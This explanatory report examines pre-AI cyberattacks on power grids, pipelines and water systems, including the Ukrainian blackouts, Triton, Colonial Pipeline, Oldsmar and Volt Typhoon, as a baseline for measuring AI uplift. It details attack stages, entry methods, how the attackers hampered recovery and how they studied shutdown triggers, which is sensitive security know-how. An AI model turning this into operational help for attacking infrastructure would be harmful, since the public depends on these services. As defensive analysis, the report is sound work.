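# Cyberattacks on power grids, water systems and pipelines before AI, as a baseline for judging what AI adds

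## How can past attacks show what AI adds?

Cyberattacks on infrastructure are attempts to disrupt power grids, water systems, pipelines and similar services through the computers that run them. The best-documented cases date from before the wide use of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Between 2015 and 2023, intruders twice cut electricity in Ukraine and reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant with malware known as Triton. In the same period, intruders extorted the US fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline and, in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon, maintained hidden access to American utilities. A reported intrusion at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, is usually listed with these cases, although what happened there is disputed. There is no public evidence of LLM use in any of the six cases.

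Past attacks give some idea of how long such an operation took without AI, which skills it needed and how much the attackers had to learn about the site. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), a paper on defending industrial systems, says that AI adds no new category of attack but amplifies behaviours that already mattered, such as reconnaissance and chaining small weaknesses into a path. If that is right, the question is which of the old requirements AI reduces, and by how much. Past attacks would be of little help if AI produced wholly new kinds of attack.

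### A pumping station and its computers

A water utility's office IT handles email, billing and payroll, and its operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or breaker adjusts the process to bring the two closer together.

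At a pumping station that keeps a town's water tank full, a level sensor in the tank reports to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer whose program starts the pump when the water falls below one mark and stops it at another. Staff watch the level on an operator interface, a screen and its software, where they can also change the marks or switch the pump themselves. If pressure in the pipe climbs too far, something other than the PLC should stop the pump. In a refinery or chemical plant, a safety system does this job, using a separate controller with its own sensors to shut the process down when a reading crosses a set threshold. Engineers traditionally kept the safety system apart from the ordinary controls so that one fault could not disable both, though NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate. A small pumping station may instead rely on a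 relief valve, which has no software for an intruder to alter.

A water system also has staff who can run it by hand. In 2023 attackers targeted PLCs made by Unitronics, including one at a US water facility. The local water authority took the system offline and switched to manual operation, with no known risk to the water supply, according to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

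Office IT practices work badly for operational technology (OT). An office can reboot a server or patch it overnight, but OT operators often have to schedule a stop days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the user need to test an update before anyone installs it. NIST puts the working life of OT components at 10 to 15 years or more, against three to five for office machines, so old flaws stay open to attackers for a long time. But much of the equipment uses specialised protocols, and an attacker who knows only office networks lacks the skills to work with them. OT used to run in isolation on proprietary hardware. It now shares operating systems and network technology with the office and is often linked to it for reporting and remote maintenance, so an intruder who gets into the billing department's computers may be able to reach the equipment that controls the pumps.

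### Breaking in, then working out what to break

In 2011 analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin described a computer intrusion as a "kill chain", a sequence of steps that defenders can interrupt. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) adapted the idea to industrial targets by splitting the attack into two stages.

Stage 1 is the intrusion, and it looks much like ordinary espionage. The attackers research the target, pick a way in (such as an infected document or a stolen password for remote access), and set up a channel for sending commands. They then explore, collecting passwords, network layouts and engineering files, many of which are stored on the office network or with a supplier. The stage ends when they have compromised the control system itself. Attackers can skip most of this stage when an operator has connected industrial equipment directly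 to the internet.

Stage 2 is the attack on the physical process. The attackers first develop something that will have the effect they want at that particular site. They usually do this off-site, using stolen data, since only a brazen attacker would experiment on a live plant. Then they test it on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy. Finally, they deliver it and set it off, perhaps while feeding the operators false readings that make everything look normal. Assante and Lee expect a long gap between the stages because of the development and testing. They also say that knocking a system out is much easier than manipulating the process in a planned way, and that keeping the ability to strike again is harder still.

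Assante and Lee's two case studies show how much time can separate the stages. The operators of Havex, a spying tool, gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, and nobody has documented a second stage. Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, went through both stages in a campaign that surfaced in 2010 and may have begun in 2006 or 2007. The first Ukrainian blackout came two months after the paper and fitted its model. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the North American electricity sector's information-sharing centre, traced both stages and rated the attackers' long reconnaissance above their tools. Assante and Lee also helped to write that analysis, so it is hardly an independent test of their model.

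An attacker needs access, OT expertise and target knowledge to complete the stages. Access means a working foothold in the victim's network and a route from office IT into OT. OT expertise is general skill with industrial devices, protocols and engineering software that an attacker could also use at other plants. Target knowledge is knowing how a particular site is built and run, and which change would do harm there. The bottleneck is whichever of the three most limits the attacker's speed or chance of success.

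Target knowledge is distinct from OT expertise. An engineer who has programmed the pumping station's make of PLC for twenty years does not know from that experience how long a full tank can supply the town, or whether a standby pump starts automatically. If the station has a spare pump and a day's stored water, an intruder who stops one pump only sets off an alarm. NIST notes that defenders, too, often need both OT specialists and experts in the particular physical process to tell what a change would do.

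### Uplift, and compared with what

Uplift is the change AI makes to an attacker's chance of success, time, cost or scale, compared with the same attacker without AI. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), the baseline is a person who still has search engines, public documents and ordinary software. Uplift is expressed as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of the human with AI and H is that of the human alone. A value of 1 means AI made no difference, and 5 means a fivefold gain. If the person could do nothing without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning sign of a wholly new capability.

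*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always show. An AI that leads an attacker to spend a week on methods that fail has given negative uplift.

What AI adds also depends on who uses it. It may let novices carry out attacks that were beyond them, while it saves experts time and money on attacks they could already carry out. A group may also run more attacks at once without any single attack becoming better. In a Google DeepMind paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) call the spread of skills to more people "capability uplift" and the gain in speed and scale "throughput uplift". AI developers choose their own reference attacker when they write safety policies. One developer's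 threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), concerns material help to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive cyber operations. A model could pass that threshold but offer little to a state's intelligence service, or fall short of it but still help such a service.

Past attacks can show roughly how the effort was divided among the parts of the work, and controlled tests can then measure how much AI speeds up a given part. The attacks alone cannot show how much effort AI would save, because there is no AI-assisted version to compare them with. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine, for example, did not repeat the operation using an AI model. Rodriguez and colleagues take a similar approach, using incident data and expert interviews to find the most demanding stages of an attack and then testing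 a model on those stages. Their seven attack types, which include phishing and denial of service, are general IT attacks, so their method applies to industrial attacks better than their test scores do.

### An invented project of 18 months

The division of effort matters because a large gain on one part of an attack can be a small gain on the whole. In a made-up example, a skilled team needs 18 months to disrupt a plant. It spends 6 months on the intrusion, then 10 months learning the plant and building tools, and then 2 months testing.

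| Months of work (invented) | Without AI | Intrusion ten times faster | Plant study and tool-building twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Learning the plant, building tools | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 12.6 | 13 |

Making the intrusion ten times faster cuts the total by 30 per cent, to 12.6 months. Even an instant intrusion would leave 12 months. Doubling the speed of the middle part saves almost as much time as making the first part ten times faster. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law: if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For the tenfold faster intrusion, p is one third and s is 10, so the whole becomes about 1.43 times faster.

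So the same AI has an uplift of 10 if the test covers only the intrusion, and 1.43 if it covers the whole project. The gap is even wider for a novice who could never break in before and now can. Their uplift on the intrusion is infinite, but if they then fail at the plant, they still haven't completed an attack.

That result is reassuring only if attackers have to take on one particular plant, and many do not. Faster access lets them look for a plant where the remaining work is quicker. In the six months that one intrusion used to take, the same team can now get into ten networks. Suppose one network in ten is so badly arranged, or so like a plant the team already understands, that the remaining work takes 3 months instead of 12. Ten intrusions have about a 65 per cent chance of reaching at least one such network, if the odds are independent, and if they do, the whole project takes nine months.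 Faster access also lets a patient attacker build up footholds for later use. Some attackers need no second stage, because a company that loses its office computers may stop production itself.

### How much weight the old cases can bear

Attacks that stop production without touching a controller are common enough to dominate the statistics. The best-known yearly count comes from Waterfall Security Solutions, a vendor of protective hardware for industrial networks, and the incident database ICS STRIVE. Their *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. It covers deliberate, publicly recorded incidents that delayed, halted or damaged something physical in industry, building automation, transport or similar infrastructure. The computers affected need not be OT. Ransomware on an ordering system counts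 if deliveries stop, and so does the GPS jamming that put a container ship aground in the Red Sea. The count excludes near misses such as the December 2025 attack on more than 30 small Polish wind and solar sites, where the attackers wrecked control devices but the power stayed on.

Only 7 of the 57 attacks hit oil and gas, water, electric power or metals and mining. States and hacktivists, who unlike most extortionists mean to cause physical effects, carried out 14 of the 57 across all industries. In earlier years, direct compromise of OT caused roughly three in ten of the outages, but for 2025, 65 per cent of the public reports gave too little detail to tell whether it was the cause. Waterfall benefits if the threat looks serious, but it did report a fall, and it publishes the full list of attacks. The larger problem is that we can learn very little from a count like this about how often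 anyone attempts an attack like Triton.

Only a few past attacks can serve as a baseline, and they are a skewed sample. A team that spent a year trying to attack a plant and gave up has no reason to announce it, and Assante and Lee note that industrial networks tend to retain little forensic evidence. These hidden failures make attacks look easier than they were. Recorded durations make them look harder, since an intruder who struck after eight months may have needed only three and spent the rest waiting for orders.

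Attacks may be rare because states hold back, so their rarity doesn't prove that they are difficult. Assante and Lee point out that spying on a plant is often worth more than damaging it, and that even an accidental disruption can have serious consequences for a state if it looks intentional. Ginter and colleagues add that states use the cheapest tool that will do the job, because an expensive one loses its value once defenders have seen it, so the public record probably understates what states can do. If attacks have been rare because they are difficult, AI should lead to more of them by making the skills easier to acquire. If they have been rare because of restraint, states that could already black out a city will not do it more often just because AI makes it easier, and any increase would come from groups that wanted to attack but weren't able to. Both explanations are probably partly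 right, and six cases are too few to separate them.

"Pre-AI" is also a loose label, because it means only that no use of LLMs is known. Chatbots reached the public in late 2022, and by early 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues could draw on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. A campaign that ran past 2022, as Volt Typhoon did, may have had help from an LLM that left no trace. The attacks in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and the Triton intrusion of 2017 came too early to have had such help.

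## What did it take to black out parts of Ukraine and reach a plant's safety system?

The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 and the Triton intrusion of 2017 all reached the second stage, the attack on the physical process. They are also unusually well documented. Investigators interviewed staff at the Ukrainian companies, several security firms analyzed the malware, and US prosecutors later detailed what they alleged about Triton in an indictment.

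### Three power companies in one afternoon

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect or cut off power lines, at three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine. The attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and left about 225,000 customers without power for several hours. E-ISAC counted at least 27 affected substations and suspected there were more. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), from the US government's response team for industrial systems, put the number above 50.

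The attackers got in by emailing office staff Word and Excel files that prompted them to switch on macros, the small programs an Office document can carry. Doing so installed BlackEnergy, a remote-access tool. The attackers used features that the systems already had, and E-ISAC found no sign that they exploited a software flaw at this or any later step.

It is less clear when the attackers first got in. E-ISAC puts the first access more than six months before the blackout and traces it to a phishing campaign that reached many Ukrainian organisations in the spring of 2015. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources, starts in May 2014, 575 days before the blackout. The incident it describes from that month is an email sent to one of the three companies in a campaign directed at Ukraine's railway administration, so the senders may not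 yet have had a plan for the grid. E-ISAC could not tell whether the attackers wanted a blackout from the start or thought of it once they were inside. The evidence supports only a range of roughly 6 to 19 months between the first access and the blackout.

The attackers spent those months getting the access they needed to pass as staff. They collected passwords, took over the servers that manage logins, and found the remote-access links from the office network to the control network. Those links apparently required only a password. At one company the intruders created accounts for themselves weeks before the attack, and ICS-CERT thought routine monitoring would have exposed them. The attackers also had to learn three distribution management systems, the software dispatchers use to monitor the grid and operate its switches, because each company used a different one.

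On the day of the attack, the attackers did most of the switching manually. Several of them took over the dispatchers' workstations, using remote-control tools that the companies had installed themselves. The dispatchers were locked out of their keyboards and mice, and could watch the attackers open the breakers but could not stop them. The attackers opened other breakers from their own computers, using a copy of the control software that connected to the company's server.

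The attackers put at least as much care into slowing the repair as into causing the blackout. They scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, which at one company would cut power to the main data centre a few hours into the attack. They changed passwords and wiped computers with a program called KillDisk. Thousands of phone calls jammed a call centre. At the substations, the attackers overwrote the internal software of the converters that carry commands from the control centre, and not even the manufacturer could revive the devices. Overwriting this software was the only part of the attack that clearly needed custom work on industrial equipment. E-ISAC was highly confident that the attackers had tested it on their own devices, but it inferred this from how smoothly the operation ran and had no direct evidence.

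The US government's public alert, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, reported that all three companies had found BlackEnergy, the malware that news reports often blamed for the blackout, on their networks. The investigators did not know whether it had played any part, and said any remote-access tool would have served. They relied on interviews and documents and could not examine the technical evidence independently. A 2021 update to the alert attributed the attack to Russian state actors. E-ISAC's analysts, who had seen some of the technical data, believed that BlackEnergy had given the attackers their first access. They said it did not cause the outage, because neither it nor KillDisk contained what was needed to do so. The attackers could easily have used other malware, but they would still have needed the months they spent learning the networks.

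*Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) attributes the attack to a highly skilled, well-funded team but calls the team's actions technically unsophisticated, because most of them would have worked on any IT system. That description seems fair for the breaker switching but less fair for the converters. It also understates the work needed to run three attacks at once on three unfamiliar systems.

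The harm stayed small because the companies could operate their substations by hand. They sent engineers out to do this, and power was back within six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory. ICS-CERT noted that the companies had no plan for such an attack but recovered quickly because their staff were used to manual operation. It warned that American utilities depend more on automation. Repairing the control systems took far longer, and more than two months later the companies still could not operate the substation breakers remotely. E-ISAC rated the effect on the country's power system as low.

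### Industroyer replaces the hands on the mouse

A year later the attackers had software to do the switching. Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride opened breakers at a transmission substation outside Kyiv belonging to Ukrenergo, which runs the national high-voltage grid. About a fifth of the city lost power for just over an hour. Researchers have tied the attack to Sandworm, the group held responsible for the 2015 blackout. Western governments identify Sandworm as part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

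Joe Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an Attack*, reconstructed the timetable from recovered logs while at the industrial security company Dragos. The first phishing emails may date from January 2016, weeks after the first blackout. A second Idaho National Laboratory study, the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on Industroyer, points to early February, about 300 days before the attack. The intruders had established themselves in the office network by October at the latest. On 1 December they entered the control network, apparently through a machine connected to both. Activity then slowed until 12 December, when they tried one administrator password on more than 100 named machines. They installed Industroyer on 16 and 17 December.

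So the final stage, from the control network to the blackout, took 16 days. That figure is a poor measure of the total effort, because the attackers brought finished software with them. Slowik found the intrusion methods so ordinary that they would "immediately be recognizable even to a junior penetration tester", someone who breaks into networks to test their defences. The attackers stole passwords with a freely available tool and otherwise relied mainly on simple scripts and commands built into Windows. They had also planted a custom backdoor, but there is no sign in the logs that they needed it.

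The industrial software took specialised work. Industroyer had a launcher with a timer, four modules that each used a different communication standard for grid equipment, and a wiper to delete files afterwards. Salazar, Castro and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Industroyers* (2024), ran it in a simulated grid and tried one module on real devices. That module could operate ABB equipment but failed or behaved erratically with Siemens models. Other parts skipped steps that the communication standards require. The researchers concluded that the developers had tested the malware only on equipment they knew the victim used, and traces in the code suggested that they had recordings of traffic from working substations. Yet the same paper describes Industroyer as a Swiss army knife, written without any one target in mind. Both descriptions can be true if the design was broad but the testing was narrow,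 in which case the attackers might have needed much more work to use it on a utility with different equipment.

Automation moved most of the work from the day of the attack to the months before it. The 2015 attack needed several people at keyboards and live connections to every company. Once Industroyer was in place, it needed neither, and it could repeat its commands faster than an operator could reverse them. But the attackers still had to choose what to switch off. When Salazar and colleagues simulated attacks on a large North American grid, opening every breaker that one company controlled did not always cause a wide blackout, because supply and demand could fall together and leave the rest of the system in balance. An attacker who wants a collapse has to know what each breaker disconnects, and the malware did not contain that information.

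### Was the blackout only the first step?

Industroyer's operators also brought a tool meant to disable four protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when its current gets dangerously high. In a 2019 paper for Dragos, Slowik argued that disabling the relays was the purpose of the whole operation.

His argument rests on the order of events. The attackers first cut the power, then wiped the computers that showed operators the state of the substation, and then tried to disable the protective relays on lines that were already dead. Disabling the relays would not worsen the blackout, but it would leave the lines unprotected when the power came back. Operators without screens would probably hurry to restore service by hand, as their colleagues had done in 2015, and would reconnect the lines without knowing that the protection was gone. A surge could then damage transmission equipment that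 takes months to replace.

None of this happened, because errors in the tool's code left the relays working, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. The attackers also reached far fewer than the hundreds of control devices they had tried to disrupt, so the blackout was smaller than the one caused by the earlier, less ambitious attack.

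Investigators recovered the tool, so there is little doubt that the attackers tried to disable the relays. Their purpose is inferred from the code and the sequence of the attack, and no captured plan or testimony confirms it. The inference is good because it explains a step that otherwise looks pointless. Idaho National Laboratory also thinks the attackers probably wanted to make manual restoration dangerous, but it worked from published analyses and adds little independent support. However, Dragos' own first report on the malware, *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), suggested that the attack might be more of a proof of concept, and predicted that such malware would cause outages of hours or a few days. Slowik himself was unsure that a working tool would have caused damage, because transmission systems have other safeguards.

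Sandworm may have become quicker at such attacks with experience. In April 2022 it tried a cleaner version of Industroyer with its targets written into the code, and that October it caused an outage through a utility's own control software. The security company Mandiant thought the industrial component of the October attack might have taken as little as two months to develop. The comparison with earlier attacks is rough because the full time from access to blackout is uncertain, and the news site The Record reported that Mandiant could not determine how the attackers first got in.

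### Triton shuts down the plant it was meant to leave running

In 2017, the Triton attackers reprogrammed safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Triconex units made by the French company Schneider Electric, were there only to prevent accidents. This was the first known use of malware against a safety system.

Disabling a safety system does no damage by itself, because the plant runs as before until something else goes wrong. To cause an explosion or a toxic release, an attacker must also use the ordinary controls to push the process out of its safe range, which takes knowledge of that particular plant. It is not publicly known whether the attackers had prepared to do this.

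*MIT Technology Review* reported in 2019 that the intruders had been in the company's office network since 2014, about three years before the attack. FireEye, the security company that investigated, said they spent almost a year in the victim's networks before reaching the engineering workstation, the computer from which staff program the safety controllers. The two figures may be measured from different points in the intrusion.

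Once at the workstation, the attackers deployed Triton quickly. FireEye took this as a sign that they had built and tested it beforehand, which would have required hardware and software that few people outside the industry own. The workstation and the controllers communicated through a proprietary protocol with no public documentation, so the developers had to work out its messages. They also found a previously unknown flaw in the controller's internal software. An engineer who knew only other makers' safety systems would have had to do much of this work from scratch. Plant staff had made the attack easier by leaving a physical key on the controllers in the position that permits reprogramming.

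The attackers' mistake was in the new code. A Triconex controller runs a copy of its program on each of three processors and compares the copies, so that one faulty part cannot cause an accident. When the copies failed a consistency check, the controllers shut the plant down safely, as they were designed to. Staff attributed the first shutdown, in June, to a mechanical problem. The second, in August, led to the investigation that uncovered the malware. The plant lost production, but no injuries or physical damage were reported.

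In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, for building the tools used in the attack. Salazar and colleagues describe the institute as a GRU subcontractor, separate from Sandworm. In March 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment charging one of the institute's employees. An indictment is an accusation, and the government has not published all the intelligence behind the attribution, but the two departments reached the same conclusion.

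The indictment also alleges that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. By then the group had done much of the device-specific engineering, so the main obstacle this time was ordinary network access.

### Where the attacks fell short

State-backed teams with time and money got into the networks in all three cases, but the 2016 and 2017 teams then made engineering mistakes. The 2016 relay tool had coding errors, and in 2017 Triton shut down a plant that it was supposed to leave running without protection. Realistic testing should catch both kinds of fault, but it is hard to do without a copy of the target. The 2015 attackers wrote almost no industrial software and achieved most of what they seem to have planned, but utility staff drove to the substations and restored power by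 hand within hours. The harm may also have been limited partly because the attackers held back.

Coding errors are a weaker protection than manual recovery, because attackers can correct them. Manual recovery works no matter how good the malware is, but only if the utility still has enough people who know how to do it and the equipment is intact. If Slowik is right about the relays, the attackers had understood this by 2016 and meant the operators' own repair work to damage the equipment.

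## What do Colonial Pipeline, Oldsmar and Volt Typhoon show about access?

The teams behind the Ukrainian blackouts and Triton had to learn how their targets worked. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 caused fuel deliveries to stop without needing that knowledge. At Oldsmar, there may have been no intruder. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has entered many American utilities, but there are no reports that it has switched anything off.

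### Colonial shuts its own pipeline

Colonial carries about 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, roughly 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the chief executive's prepared statement to the US Senate, gives the timetable. Just before 5:00 on the morning of 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on an office-network computer. A control-centre supervisor ordered a halt, staff began the shutdown at 5:55, and by 6:10 they had closed all 5,500 miles of pipeline. They began returning the whole system to service on the evening of 12 May, more than five days later.

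The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, had entered through an old account on a virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to reach the office network from outside. Colonial thought the account was out of use, and its penetration tests had missed it. The account required only a password. The password was complicated, but an employee had apparently also used it on another website, and hackers got it from there, according to the Texas Food and Fuel Association's *Colonial CEO Says Poor Password Practices Led to Ransomware Attack*. The attackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then encrypted the office systems.

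By the time of the hearing a month later, investigators had found no evidence that DarkSide reached the pipeline's OT. Colonial did not know that on 7 May, and probably not for days afterwards. In the hearing transcript, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), Blount said that even a "one percent chance" of a compromised OT system justified the shutdown. DarkSide needed no OT expertise to stop the pipeline because Colonial's own controllers, who knew how to shut down a pipeline of that size safely, did so in fifteen minutes.

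Colonial stopped the pipeline quickly, but restarting it depended on the computers that DarkSide had encrypted. The company ran small sections by hand and considered running the whole line that way, but its operations team decided that repairing the critical IT systems would be faster. Blount said that many of the people who had once run such pipelines manually had retired. The Ukrainian utilities, by contrast, still had staff used to manual operation in 2015. Blount had an interest in presenting the shutdown as the only responsible choice, but a company more certain of the barrier between its two networks might have kept pumping.

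Colonial paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, on 8 May. In June the Department of Justice seized 63.7 of them, or 85 per cent, but the price had fallen and they were worth only about $2.3 million. The decryption tool Colonial got in return for the ransom worked imperfectly, and a month after the attack the company was still restoring seven finance systems.

According to one senator, nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, and panic buying made the shortage worse. The disruption lasted far longer than either Ukrainian blackout, though the attackers had not finished the first stage of the industrial kill chain. The shutdown depended on Colonial's caution, so DarkSide could not decide whether the pipeline would stop or for how long. Colonial's staff also kept the line under pressure so that it could restart quickly, and nothing broke. An extortionist doesn't need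 control over the shutdown or lasting damage to collect a ransom. A state that wanted to cut off the fuel on a particular day and keep it off would need a more reliable method.

### The poisoning attempt that may have been a slip of the mouse

Three months before the Colonial attack, officials in Florida announced what looked like a much more alarming case. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) described an unlawful intrusion on 5 February at the plant, which serves a city of about 15,000 people. Good Morning America reported that someone using remote access had apparently raised the sodium hydroxide setting from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, controls the acidity of drinking water in small doses and is the main ingredient of liquid drain cleaner. The episode lasted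 three to five minutes, and an operator who saw the change reversed it immediately.

Besides the operator, the plant had acidity alarms. Al Braithwaite, the city manager, said at the time that they would have alerted staff early enough to correct the extra lye, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). So even on the first account, the supposed attacker had access to the lye setting but no apparent plan for getting past the alarms. Local officials were certain that an intrusion had occurred, and the mayor told the city council, "We were breached, there's no question," in a meeting that ProPublica described. Federal agencies sent water utilities a joint warning.

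In March 2023 Braithwaite, who had since left the job, told a conference that the incident had been a "non-event", resolved in two minutes. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported his explanation that an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then reported it. Officials had praised the same employee for catching the hacker. In April the FBI said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar’s water supply never happened, official says* (2023).

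The FBI's statement is weaker than Braithwaite's, though the two are often conflated. Braithwaite said the bureau had concluded, after four months and a grand jury subpoena, that the attack "didn't happen". The bureau said only that it had not found evidence of one, and industrial networks often have too few records to rule out an intruder. ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* attributed the employee-error explanation to both, while Bay News 9 attributed it to Braithwaite alone. Braithwaite is also not a neutral witness, because he had publicly vouched for the original account. Employee error is still the better explanation because it accounts for both the absurd setting and the lack of evidence of an intruder.

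Whether Oldsmar counts as an attack matters a good deal in a baseline of only six cases. If it was one, someone with no known preparation reached a town's chemical controls and changed them within minutes. In the other cases, the only attackers known to have commanded breakers or reprogrammed safety controllers were well-funded state teams that prepared for months. Counting Oldsmar makes amateurs' results without AI look fairly good, so AI would seem to give them little uplift. If Oldsmar is left out, the baseline for amateurs falls towards zero, and the first amateur who succeeds with AI will look like a dramatic change.

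It is safest to leave Oldsmar out of the count of attacks, but that doesn't mean water plants were hard to reach. Outsiders gained access to a US water utility's controllers in the Unitronics campaign of 2023. And whoever made the change at Oldsmar, the plant's software let a single user set a chemical dose to 111 times its normal level.

### Volt Typhoon stays for years

Volt Typhoon came to public attention in May 2023, when Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026). By February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and others had high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access now so that disruption is possible later (*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent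 Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam.

The advisory describes a fairly standard break-in. The group first studied the organisation and its key IT staff. It then exploited a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall. It often used publicly available code for this, though it could also find new flaws itself. Once inside, it obtained an administrator's password and copied the database of everyone else's.

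After that the group did very little. It seldom installed malware and worked mostly with the administrative tools already on the victim's computers, a practice called "living off the land" that gives security software little to detect. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours. It returned mainly to collect new passwords, and at one victim it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

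In this way Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks for at least five years, which puts the earliest break-ins in 2019 or before, though Bamber and Shelley date the campaign only from mid-2021. The group may have had everything it needed long before the five years were up. Keeping access that long takes upkeep, because staff change passwords and replace equipment, and the group has to keep returning to deal with those changes. It also has to maintain the hijacked routers it uses to hide its traffic. US authorities disrupted one network of these routers, and by October 2026 the group had built another, according to *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

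Most of Volt Typhoon's confirmed access was to office IT, but in one case the group moved into a control system and was in a position to reach a second. At a water utility, it spent nine months working towards a server next to the OT. That server held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA said the group potentially had access to those sites, but did not report that the group had used the connections.

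### What the intruders wanted from Littleton

In November 2023 the FBI phoned the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts, to say that Volt Typhoon was in its network. Littleton was one of about 200 organisations on the FBI's list. The American Public Power Association reported that Nick Lawler, who ran the utility, thought the call was a scam. Littleton generates no electricity and is not part of the bulk power system, so Lawler could not see why it would matter to the US government, let alone China's.

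The intruders had been there since February. An outside contractor had failed to install a firewall patch, and the network was flat, so an administrator's password opened all of it. Federal officials then asked to leave the intruders in place for about another month to watch how they worked. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives the total stay as more than 300 days, which must include part of the month under observation.

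Dragos, which helped with the investigation, told SecurityWeek that the intruders wanted the utility's OT operating procedures and data on the physical layout of its grid. The company had seen the group take similar maps from other victims. CISA's advisory describes a separate theft of diagrams and documents about control systems, protective relays and switchgear.

With these files, an attacker can learn about the target without visiting the site or experimenting on it. A map of the lines would help an attacker work out what each breaker disconnects, and written procedures would suggest how staff would respond. The files don't fully replace testing, because drawings go out of date and staff may not follow the procedures. But they stay useful after the intruders have gone. In its case study, Dragos wrote that Littleton had changed its network design "to remove any advantages for the adversary."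 That may be true of the computers, which Littleton rebuilt from scratch, but a map of the power lines would presumably still be accurate.

Accounts differ on how close the intruders came to the equipment. According to MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article, barriers inside the network kept them out of the OT. That is hard to reconcile with Lawler's description of a flat network, or with the Dragos case study, which lists mixed IT and OT traffic among the utility's problems. Dragos says it detected the group "close to" the OT. *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*, in The Record, reports that Dragos withheld some details because of continuing law enforcement operations. None of these accounts mentions tampering with the equipment.

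### Learning what makes a process stop

In February 2026, Dragos moved VOLTZITE, its name for activity that overlaps with Volt Typhoon's, up to Stage 2 of the industrial kill chain. Dragos (2026) reported that the group had used the software on engineering workstations to extract configuration files and alarm data, and had investigated which operating conditions would trigger a shutdown. The group had also reached the operations of US pipeline companies through cellular gateways, which connect remote equipment over the mobile network.

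An attacker who knows what makes a process shut down could create or fake that condition, and may not need to defeat the process's protection as Triton's developers tried to do. The plant would then stop itself, much as Colonial did, but when the attacker chose. Since such shutdowns exist to prevent accidents, the likely harm would be lost output rather than an explosion. The data could also be used in other ways. Alarm settings, for example, would be just as useful to someone who wanted to avoid setting off alarms.

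Dragos found that VOLTZITE gets some of its access to utilities from a separate group, SYLVANITE, which breaks in through flaws in internet-facing devices. Cybersecurity Dive linked SYLVANITE to an incident at a US utility in May 2025. This handover suggests that getting in has become fairly routine for these groups, leaving the specialists free to work on the OT. However, capable AI models were widely available by 2025, so this recent activity is not a clean pre-AI baseline.

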